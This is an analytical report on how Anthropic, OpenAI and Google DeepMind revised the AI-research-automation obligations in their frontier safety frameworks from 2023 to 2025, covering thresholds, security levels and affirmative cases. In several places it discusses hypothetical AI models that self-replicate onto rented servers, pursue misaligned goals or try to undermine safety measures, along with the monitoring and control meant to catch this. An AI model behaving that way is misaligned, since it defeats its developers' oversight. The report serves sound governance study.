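# How AI research automation obligations in frontier safety frameworks were revised, 2023 to 2025

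## Safety frameworks and how to read a change in them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which abilities in a model would trigger which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy by the end of 2025.

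Safety frameworks are built from conditional promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, writes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In his example, a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

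The "if" half is the capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and the "then" half is the obligation. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same text, because the company has to do little more than testing until a model reaches the threshold. But the promise is worth something only if people can tell when a model has reached it and somebody makes the company act.

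For most of the period, the company that wrote a framework also decided how to apply it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a model has stayed below a threshold, and the board approves changes to the policy. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

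In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. It gave the sensible reason that rushed tests are worse. Still, the same company wrote the rule, broke it, judged how much that mattered and changed the rule. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own thresholds.

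### Why AI research became a trigger of its own

AI research automation means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the work of building better AI systems. The danger comes from the later models it helps produce, whereas a recipe for a pathogen could be used to harm people directly. Developers need time to test each new model, work out which safeguards it needs and build them. If AI does much of the research, the next model may arrive before developers have finished this work on the last one.

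OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) that it covers AI research automation because new capabilities and risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system, could emerge faster than its current oversight can identify and contain them. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it added its own threshold in 2024. Google DeepMind, in the wording that METR quotes, is also concerned about who obtains the resulting models, citing the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Someone who steals a model that can do AI research could use it to make more models.

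An obligation on AI research automation that applies only at public release would also miss the most important use, because the most likely user of a model for AI research is its developer. The risk can begin with internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, months before any customer sees it. Safeguards against weapons advice can wait until the model goes on sale, because the user of concern is someone outside the company.

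The early frameworks mostly did not separate AI research automation from other kinds of autonomy. They relied on model autonomy, a broad category covering a model's ability to act, acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself without human help. A model is automating AI research when, for example, it reads the results of last week's training runs, thinks of a better training method, and codes and tests it, all on the company's machines and at the company's request. A model that copies itself onto a rented server, pays the rent through freelance work online and starts more copies is showing autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The research model stays on the company's machines, while a self-copying model might spread widely and still be no use to a researcher. General autonomy is broader than either. A model that runs an online shop for a month without instructions is highly autonomous,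 but it neither builds AI nor copies itself.

Tests for different risks can overlap. Anthropic has used a single checkpoint, the ability to complete software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, as an early sign of both research automation and self-replication. OpenAI separates the two, and says one reason is that its tests for self-improvement are distinct. Both positions are defensible, because two dangers can share an early warning sign and later diverge.

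### Measuring the pace of progress

A threshold about speed needs a unit, usually effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training a model) adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old training method would have with ten times the calculation, effective compute has risen tenfold, whatever hardware the developer used.

Anthropic estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase a year. Together, these give just under twelvefold a year. Anthropic then multiplies by three to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, for a total of about 35-fold. Because Anthropic calls this last factor an informal estimate and it triples the total, a threshold based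 on this combined measure is much less precise than it looks. Anthropic also warns that the concept is fairly new and that the company may replace it.

The unit lets us roughly estimate whether testing could keep up with faster progress. Anthropic's policy called for full tests once a model was at least four times ahead of the last fully tested one in effective compute, with a six-month limit to catch later improvements. Anthropic hoped to finish the tests within about a month. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a fourfold gain takes nearly seven months. If progress ran ten times as fast, the same gain would take about three weeks, so the next model would be due for testing before the tests on the last one had ended.

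### Security levels and affirmative cases

One of the two duties that recur in the clauses on AI research is to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the class of attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 3 attackers such as organised criminals and disgruntled employees, and level 5 the best-resourced state operations. RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what states can do, so a promise of level 4 or 5 is based on less certain knowledge than a promise of level 2.

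Google DeepMind's levels follow RAND's. Anthropic uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An ASL covers deployment safeguards as well as security, and the ASL-3 security standard excludes states that specifically target Anthropic. In 2023 "ASL-3" could also mean a kind of model, but since October 2024 it has meant only a set of safeguards. The list of attackers a standard covers is therefore a better guide than its label, because a company can remove an attacker from the list without changing the label.

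Guarding weights also doesn't protect the ideas a model produces when it does AI research, which can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the attacker-graded levels to this kind of know-how, but it was published in July 2026, well after the developers had written their 2025 duties.

The other recurring duty is to write an affirmative case, which Google DeepMind calls a safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence, that a model's risks are acceptably low. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may continue only if it can show why the danger is small, whereas an ordinary test lets the developer continue unless the test finds a danger. For a model that does AI research, Anthropic wants the case to cover the model's capabilities, evidence about whether its goals match what its developers intended, and mitigations such as monitoring.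 How much protection this gives depends heavily on who judges the case, and at both companies insiders make the final decision.

### The texts and their dates

The revisions from 2023 to 2025 appear in nine texts. The Anthropic dates are the effective dates Anthropic lists for each version. RAND dates OpenAI's first framework, a beta, to 18 December 2023. The Google DeepMind series runs from Google DeepMind (2024) to the company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025).

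| Date | Developer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 |
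| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |

The order matters a little because the developers read one another's frameworks. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic has since issued five more versions of its framework, all between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued one more in April 2026.

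### Taking an obligation apart

An obligation has four parts: the threshold, the evidence that counts as reaching it, the action due, and the time by which it is due. Here is an invented clause with all of them:

> If the company's own tests show that a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company must have security level 3 in place before staff use the model in their research.

The threshold is the ability to do a junior researcher's work, the evidence is the company's own tests, the action is to apply security level 3, and the deadline is when staff first use the model. A revision can change any of these without changing the others, and it can do so in five ways.

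| Kind of change | What happens to the invented clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The company must also write an affirmative case | A new action joins the old one |
| Tighten | "Before staff use the model" becomes "before training ends" | The same action falls due sooner |
| Loosen | "Junior" becomes "senior" | A model must be more capable before anything is due |
| Make conditional | "Unless a competitor has released a similar model" goes in at the end | The duty now hangs on somebody else's conduct |
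| Drop | "Before staff use the model in their research" comes out | The action remains, with no deadline |

Conditions about competitors usually appeal to marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds, given the models that others have already released.

Changes to the evidence are the hardest to classify. Tests can miss an ability that different prompting or extra training might bring out. They can also overstate the ability of a model that has memorised similar problems. Because most tests are easier than the real task, passing one does not prove that the model has the dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment piece therefore recommends a buffer, so that the obligation applies once tests suggest the model is near the threshold. A developer that shrinks the buffer loosens the obligation even if the wording of the threshold stays the same.

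Some changes tighten a framework in one respect and loosen it in another. In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with an affirmative case that a model was still far from the threshold. This tightened the framework by requiring the company to make an argument, but it also left outsiders without a fixed score to check.

The verb also affects how binding a clause is. Under another invented clause, "security level 4 is required", a company that skips level 4 has broken its policy. Changing the clause to "we expect to require security level 4" makes it a forecast about a rule that hasn't been written yet, so a company that changes its mind hasn't broken its policy. "We recommend security level 4" is advice, possibly to others, and at most gives critics a standard to cite against the company.

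Real frameworks contain all of these. Anthropic's 2025 policy uses both "is required" and "we expect" in a single entry on AI research. Google DeepMind recommends its security levels as the minimum the whole field should apply (Google DeepMind, 2025). Two developers can therefore publish similar security measures when only one has committed to following them.

Developers' change logs are more useful for the reasons they give than as a record of what changed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi warned readers not to rely on the change log at the back of OpenAI's 2025 framework because it was incomplete. It is safer to compare the old and new clauses directly. If a duty is missing from the new version and the log doesn't mention it, the duty counts as dropped without a stated reason.

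## Anthropic, 2023 to 2024: an AI research threshold replaces a self-replication trigger

Anthropic's first framework, in force from 19 September 2023, attached no obligations to a model's ability to do AI research. It required stronger safeguards only if a model could help people cause a catastrophe, chiefly with weapons, or showed early signs of self-replication. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the self-replication trigger with a threshold for AI research. A model had to be much more capable to reach the new threshold than to set off the old trigger, and Anthropic loosened its testing rules at the same time.

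### The self-replication trigger

Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic planned to test for this with advice from ARC Evals, which later became METR. Each task was meant to take a competent but not world-class expert roughly two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it would meet the trigger if it passed at least half of the tasks.

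Anthropic deliberately set this bar low. It listed five tasks, so "half" meant three, and three successes in fifty attempts were enough if each came on a different task. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task has about an even chance of passing it in ten attempts, because 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52. Anthropic argued that a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten can probably be improved without much trouble until it succeeds far more often.

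The rules for running the tests also leaned towards caution. Testers had to use the best methods they knew for drawing out a model's abilities, and to train it to be helpful so that it wouldn't refuse. They could spend about $1,000 on computing per attempt, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time. A person read the records of failed attempts to check whether the set-up was at fault. A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training budget would bring it to the threshold, since someone who stole the model could do that work too.

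Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders. Three called for skills that an attacker would use on other people's computer systems, and one was ordinary programming on an open-source web project. The fifth was to fine-tune a small open language model, which means training it further, so that it behaved differently when asked a particular question. This task resembled AI research, because the model being tested had to rent hardware, build a data set, run the training and show that the result worked. But Anthropic wanted evidence about survival in the wild, and the task counted no more than the others. A model could pass it and one other task without setting off the trigger.

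Anthropic judged that a model at this level would probably fail to persist in the real world and would struggle to get past even simple security. It worried instead that someone would steal the weights, and that later improvements would enable a model that could almost replicate itself to do so. The self-replication test therefore led mainly to a requirement to protect the weights from theft.

### What Anthropic had to do when a test fired

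Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs, and at least every three months. The "safety buffer" between the trigger and the dangerous level was to be sixfold in effective compute. A model that narrowly missed the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) short of the dangerous level. That margin is about two months of progress at the twelvefold yearly growth that Anthropic's later estimates imply.

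What came next depended on whether Anthropic had the ASL-3 "containment measures" ready:

- If they were ready, Anthropic had to switch them on before training continued.
- If they were not, it had to pause training and work out whether the model was really close to the danger or the test had been too cautious.
- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed.
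- If the model really was close, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once, and executives including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

The containment measures were mostly about security. Anthropic had to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing the model weights, and ensure that states couldn't steal them without significant expense. It had to restrict access to training techniques to people who needed to know them. It also had to define ASL-4, with tests for its warning signs, before training any model past the ASL-3 trigger.

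Version 1.0 had separate rules for using an ASL-3 model, including use by Anthropic's own staff. The company had to log staff prompts and the model's outputs, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world. Anthropic named research and development as one of the internal uses, so the rules required monitoring a highly autonomous model while it did research, even though version 1.0 had no obligation specific to AI research.

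Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) praised the promise to pause in *Responsible Scaling*, a review from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and recommended that other companies adopt it. They were less happy with the trigger, because a score of half the tasks is difficult to convert into a level of risk to society. They wanted thresholds based on the yearly probability of a catastrophe. According to a survey they cite, the highest yearly probability that regulators and industries in other fields will tolerate for an event killing a thousand or more people ranges from one in ten thousand to one in ten billion. Anthropic could measure its trigger, but nobody could have placed a result such as three tasks out of five on that scale.

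### AI research in the ASL-4 sketch

Version 1.0 mentioned "autonomous AI research" only near the end, among thoughts on ASL-4 that Anthropic called an early guess and expected to change. The entry described a model whose weights "would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". For example, someone who stole the weights would become much more likely to build a system that met the other ASL-4 criteria, such as one that could replicate indefinitely in the real world.

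Anthropic was worried about proliferation, specifically what somebody else would do with a stolen model. The entry doesn't mention the possibility that Anthropic's own research might speed up until the company could no longer test the results properly. A year later, that possibility became its main reason for the new threshold.

The sketch also included safeguards:

- security that would make theft prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees and from the model itself
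- an affirmative case that the company's models would not try to undermine its safety measures
- automatic monitoring of all use, inside and outside the company, for attempts to steal weights or tamper with training runs
- external audits to verify the other measures

None of this was binding, but it is a useful baseline because in 2024 Anthropic attached versions of the security measures and the affirmative case to its AI research threshold and left out the monitoring and audits.

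### The AI research threshold of October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made AI research a separate threshold. A model would reach it if it could either "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, meaning the growth of effective compute. Anthropic feared that AI progress would outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It added that a model reaching this threshold might be an early warning that models could soon automate research in other fields.

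Anthropic quantified the acceleration. A model would meet the condition if Anthropic observed or projected a 1,000-fold rise, within one year, in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. That is roughly two years of growth at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024, which was about 35-fold a year (35² is 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000).

The threshold squares the yearly figure of 35, which also squares any error in that figure. The 35 includes an informal factor of three, which becomes a factor of nine when squared. Without the informal factor, the threshold would be about 140-fold.

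The model is also supposed to cause the acceleration, but the figure doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of extra spending on chips, and it refers to the world's best model, whoever built it. If Anthropic waited until it had observed a thousandfold increase over a year, the model responsible might already have been in use for most of that year. In practice, Anthropic would therefore have to rely on its own projection.

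For the other route, Anthropic said it would assess performance on representative tasks, but it did not name the tasks or set a pass mark. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job would not meet the "fully" requirement, although Anthropic could run thousands of copies of it and might get a large speed-up. The two routes describe quite different situations, and Anthropic split them into separate thresholds in March 2025.

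ASL-3 security was the only safeguard that Anthropic required at the AI research threshold. It wrote that it "expected" to also require security strong enough to stop states, especially in the case of dramatic acceleration, and a strong affirmative case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It said it would specify both more precisely once its models could do software tasks of two to eight hours. If a model had crossed the threshold the day after publication, Anthropic would not have been required to write anything about the model's goals.

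ASL-3 security did not have to protect against states that target Anthropic, and this gap matters more for an AI research threshold than for a weapons threshold. Anthropic justified the gap by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to these states' ability to do harm. That is reasonable for a model that helps a novice build a weapon, because states already employ weapons experts, but much less reasonable for a model that can replace AI researchers, which would be very valuable to a state with its own AI programme. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem, since it expected to need stronger security.

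The exclusion was new, as the 2023 standard had included making theft expensive for states. The 2024 changelog describes the revised list of attackers as a clarification, but the revision weakens the required protection against states that target Anthropic.

### From trigger to checkpoint

In 2024, Anthropic turned the level of ability that had required ASL-3 safeguards in 2023 into a "checkpoint", which a model reached if it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks without help. A model that can't do these tasks surely can't replace a researcher, so Anthropic treated failure at the checkpoint as enough to show that a model had not reached the AI research threshold.

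If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test for the full AI research threshold, specify the safeguards attached to it, and consider whether other abilities needed thresholds. It would also publish an update on its security, and it aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or to be close to meeting it. Version 1.0 had instead required Anthropic to pause training of a model at about the same level until ASL-3 containment measures were in place, unless it found that the test had been too cautious.

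Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. This is plausible, since even in 2023 it had thought that such a model was unlikely to survive on its own. But the changelog includes nothing about what Anthropic had learned in the meantime, so an outsider couldn't check whether the evidence had changed or only the company's tolerance for risk.

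Anthropic could have moved the self-replication trigger to a higher level but didn't. Version 2.0 ties no safeguard to a model's ability to earn its own money and run copies of itself on a large scale, though Anthropic mentions autonomous replication as something that may deserve similar attention. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), points to a related change of vocabulary. The 2023 policy dealt with "containment", which covered both a model escaping by itself and people stealing it, while the 2024 policy refers only to "security".

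Under version 1.0, a model that met either ASL-3 trigger was subject to every ASL-3 safeguard, including the rules on logging and monitoring internal use. In 2024 Anthropic also began matching safeguards to particular abilities, and the AI research threshold required only the security standard. Anthropic could therefore have internally used a model capable of replacing a junior researcher under the ordinary ASL-2 rules for use.

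Anthropic wanted safeguards to be more targeted. That makes sense for most of the ASL-3 rules on use, which exist to stop customers from getting help with weapons. But the rule on logging what an autonomous model does for the company's own researchers was probably the old ASL-3 rule best suited to the risk that Anthropic had just written into its policy.

### Looser testing, and the shortfalls behind it

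Anthropic had already argued in May 2024, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, that overly specific requirements would not last where research questions were still open. In version 2.0, it applied that argument to nearly every number in the testing rules. It lengthened the testing interval, replaced fixed tests with an affirmative case, and dropped both the sixfold buffer and the rule about spending 1% of the training budget on drawing out a model's abilities.

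Some of these changes followed from Anthropic's review of its first year. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the five placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the rules required an update. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting the model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence.

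Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal. In the forum discussion, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged that the missing techniques had made the tests significantly understate what the models could do, but said the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would not have changed the result.

The buffer was the most serious loss. With a sixfold buffer and a test at every fourfold step, a model that stayed below the trigger at one test would, on paper, still be below the dangerous level at the next. Without the buffer, a model could be just short of the AI research threshold at one test and well past it before the next. Anthropic replaced the fixed number with informal forecasts of how the model's results might improve before the next round, and the executive in charge of the policy could order a smaller step between tests when a model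 was only just below a threshold. But Anthropic had never been able to measure the old buffer reliably, so it gave less protection in practice than on paper.

Version 2.0 was stricter in some places. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. This partly addressed a complaint by Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who had found almost nothing in version 1.0 about telling governments of risks.

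The 2024 revision kept the commitment to pause but made it more flexible. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If the interim security measures were inadequate, Anthropic would delete the weights, where in 2023 it had promised only to consider doing so. It also would not train an equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was ready. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

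| What changed in October 2024 | Kind of change | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold, with ASL-3 security | Added | Progress could outrun its ability to evaluate risks |
| A model counts as over a threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise | Tightened | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Full tests every six months, previously three | Loosened | The shorter interval put frequency ahead of quality |
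| States that target Anthropic fall outside ASL-3 security | Loosened | Presented as a clarification |
| No set point in training by which Anthropic must define ASL-4 | Loosened | None in the changelog |
| Self-replication trigger, with a checkpoint left in its place | Dropped | Abilities at that level do not need ASL-3 |
| Logging of internal use once a model is highly autonomous | Dropped | Safeguards should fit particular abilities |
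| Sixfold safety buffer | Dropped | The science cannot yet support a precise figure |
| Board approval of new tests | Dropped | The best tests change too often |

### Were the old triggers really measurable?

The main public criticism came from Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. A reader quoted him at length in a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He compared the 50% success rate in version 1.0 with the new threshold about replacing a researcher, and concluded that Anthropic had moved from precise definitions to vague descriptions. He argued that the company could now change its standards as models improved, and that outsiders had to trust it to handle matters well. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

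The reply in the discussion was that the new policy was indeed vaguer, but that the old one had never been precise. Version 1.0 defined the trigger as 50% success on "the tasks listed" in an appendix, where Anthropic wrote that the five tasks were examples and would almost certainly change substantially. Because the tasks could change while the 50% threshold stayed fixed, a company could keep a model under the threshold for quite a long time by choosing harder tasks.

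A dispute in the same thread shows that the trigger was unclear even to someone who follows these policies closely. The post's author had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own policy, because a 2024 test report on the model Claude 3 Opus called the 50% score a "yellow line", while he read it as the ASL-3 threshold itself. The Anthropic employee answered that a yellow line is the score above which the company can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, so the dispute was only about words. Another reader reread the text and concluded that the threshold referred to a general class of tasks, of which the five were a sample. The author apologised and withdrew the accusation.

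I think the critics are right on a narrower point, that version 2.0 made it easier for Anthropic to change a test. If a model triggered a test under version 1.0, Anthropic could decide that the test was too cautious, but it then had to write new tests, get the board's approval and publish the revised policy before resuming training. Under version 2.0, staff choose the tests without the board's approval, and the executives who judge the results need only inform the board before deployment. It is doubtful how well the old procedure would have constrained Anthropic, which had already replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy.

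The post's author wanted strong third-party audits to check the company's judgement. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no outside group able to carry them out. Someone from METR then wrote that METR did have limited capacity, but that the bigger obstacle was how much access and information companies were willing to share. Some kinds of oversight, this person added, needed fairly little labour, such as placing an observer inside a company. That answer seems to me to undercut Anthropic's defence, because the company could have granted access.

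The author also conceded a point about the new ASL-3 security standard, which he had criticized for no longer listing specific measures. A reader persuaded him that nobody yet knows which measures will work best, so promising particular ones in advance would waste effort. He came to prefer general duties, provided that outsiders audit them.

The trend towards judgement extended beyond Anthropic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and found that thresholds often use subjective language without measurable conditions. Anthropic relied more on judgement as its tests became too easy for its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by early 2026 the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers was based mainly on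 a survey of 16 staff.

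## Anthropic, spring 2025: two AI research levels with different duties

Anthropic's 2024 threshold attached the same duties to two different kinds of model. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic gave each kind its own threshold. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 if it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". On 14 May, in version 2.2, Anthropic rewrote a footnote about which of its employees its security had to protect against.

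In two updates that it called "minor", Anthropic added a duty, withdrew an expectation, dropped a promise from 2023 and narrowed its security standard. It made these changes in a few lines and left most of the text the same.

### Dividing up the duties

| | Single threshold (2024) | AI R&D-4 (2025) | AI R&D-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Replace an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerate progress | Replace an entry-level researcher | Dramatically accelerate progress |
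| Minimum security | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-4 |
| Protection against theft by states | Expected | Not mentioned | Required |
| Affirmative case on misaligned goals | Expected | Promised | Expected |

Anthropic now promised to write an affirmative case for any model that reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4. In 2024 it had only expected to require one. The company must identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain, with evidence on capabilities, alignment and mitigations, how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. For a model that rewrites training code, Anthropic might argue that it searched for hidden goals and found none, and that staff review every change the model makes to the code that monitors it.

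In 2024, Anthropic had also expected a "strong" case, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". It removed both phrases in 2025 without mentioning this in the changelog. Losing the accountability phrase matters more, because a company can argue well on paper for monitoring that fails in practice, and somebody should be accountable for both the argument and the monitoring. Anthropic also deleted a line saying that it would assess whether a model could replace a researcher "by performance on representative tasks". That line was the only indication of what would count as evidence, and removing it gave Anthropic more room to use the staff judgements it later relied on.

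The policy is unclear about when the affirmative case is due. Anthropic lists it among the "Required Safeguards", which must be in place before it deploys a model past the threshold or trains further. But the policy contains detailed criteria for judging ASL-3 security and none for the affirmative case, and a footnote allows training to continue once ASL-3 security is in place. Anthropic therefore seems free to keep training a model that can replace its junior researchers before it has completed the affirmative case that doing so is safe.

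On security, Anthropic moved the other way for the same model. In 2024 it had expected to need protection against states for either kind of model, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". In 2025 it kept that protection for AI R&D-5 but didn't mention states at AI R&D-4. Anthropic broke no promise, because the 2024 wording stated an expectation rather than a duty. But that wording had implied that a model able to replace researchers would be worth a state's effort to steal, and Anthropic gave no reason for withdrawing it.

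Anthropic attached no deployment standard to either threshold, although its deployment standards cover use by both employees and customers. The affirmative case is therefore the only duty at AI R&D-4 that directly concerns what a model does while it works inside the company.

At AI R&D-5, Anthropic turned the expectation of protection against theft by states into a requirement. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 security standard, so the requirement was only a clause in brackets saying that the standard would provide this protection. Anthropic also added a rule that it must describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trains or deploys any model that reaches that threshold.

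The policy gives little detail on what happens if a model reaches AI R&D-5 before Anthropic is ready. The rules on interim measures, deleting weights and pausing training apply only when Anthropic lacks ASL-3 safeguards. However, Anthropic may deploy or store a model past one threshold if it has confirmed the model is sufficiently far from the next. A model past AI R&D-5 does not meet that condition, so by implication Anthropic would have to delete it or amend the policy.

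Oddly, Anthropic promises an affirmative case at AI R&D-4 but only "expects" to need one at AI R&D-5. This usually won't matter, because most models that dramatically accelerate progress will also be able to do a junior researcher's job. But a model could be very good at finding cheaper ways to train models and still be too bad at debugging a cluster or writing up results to "fully" automate that job. It could then reach AI R&D-5 without reaching AI R&D-4, and Anthropic would not yet have committed to making a case about the model's goals.

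### The thousandfold year

Anthropic kept its 2024 definition of dramatic acceleration, two years of average progress within a single year, and the corresponding figure of roughly 1,000-fold. To get this figure, Anthropic multiplies yearly factors for compute (4.2), algorithms (2.8) and improvements after the main training run (3), which gives about 35, then squares and rounds the result. The first two factors come from estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The third is an informal estimate for which Anthropic cites no source.

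The rounding removes only about three weeks' progress, but an error in the informal figure of 3 would matter more. If the true figure were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 5, about 3,500-fold. To apply the AI R&D-5 figure as written, Anthropic would have to measure the effect of these later improvements, but it concedes elsewhere in the same policy that it doesn't yet have a metric for this.

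The threshold is also harder to reach than "two years in one" suggests, because automated researchers can improve algorithms and post-training methods but can't easily speed up chip factories. If compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two factors would have to supply a 238-fold gain between them (1,000 ÷ 4.2), compared with their normal 8.4-fold (2.8 × 3). Since 8.4^2.57 ≈ 238, research would have to run at about 2.6 times its normal pace. A model that doubled the pace would produce roughly 300-fold progress in a year (4.2 × 8.4²), and Anthropic would have no obligations under AI R&D-5.

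Even at this threshold, Anthropic might manage to test its models on schedule. Thousandfold growth in a year amounts to about five fourfold increases (4^5 = 1,024), so full tests would fall due about every ten weeks, and Anthropic aims to finish them in about a month. Building new safeguards that quickly would be much harder, particularly for a security standard it had not yet written.

### The promise to stay one level ahead

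In 2023 Anthropic compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it". It couldn't say what the higher safety levels should contain, so it promised to stay one level ahead. It would define the evaluations for ASL-4 before training models past the ASL-3 triggers, those for ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on.

Anthropic had already weakened this promise in 2024. Version 2.0 committed it to adding ASL-4 thresholds and testing against them before deploying a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, but allowed it to train the model first. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the promise altogether, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, whenever it upgrades its safeguards, it will reconsider the whole list of thresholds, add any for which the new safeguards would be insufficient,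 and test the model against them.

The explanation is a valid reason to drop the levels, but not the promise. AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4 security and no deployment standard, while Anthropic expects its higher weapons threshold to require both, so there is no single "ASL-4 model" to write tests for. Anthropic could still have promised to publish its tests for AI R&D-5 before training any model past AI R&D-4. Under the replacement, it works out what comes next while it upgrades its safeguards, when the model that made the upgrade necessary may already exist.

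The change attracted public criticism on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the newsletter Obsolete accused the company of releasing the model without having defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying the board has to approve every revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked.

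Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and was writing in a personal capacity, said a similar accusation on a forum was false. He said the policy's ASL-4 thresholds were CBRN-4 (the higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4. He said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release and found that it reached neither. The accuser apologised and withdrew the claim.

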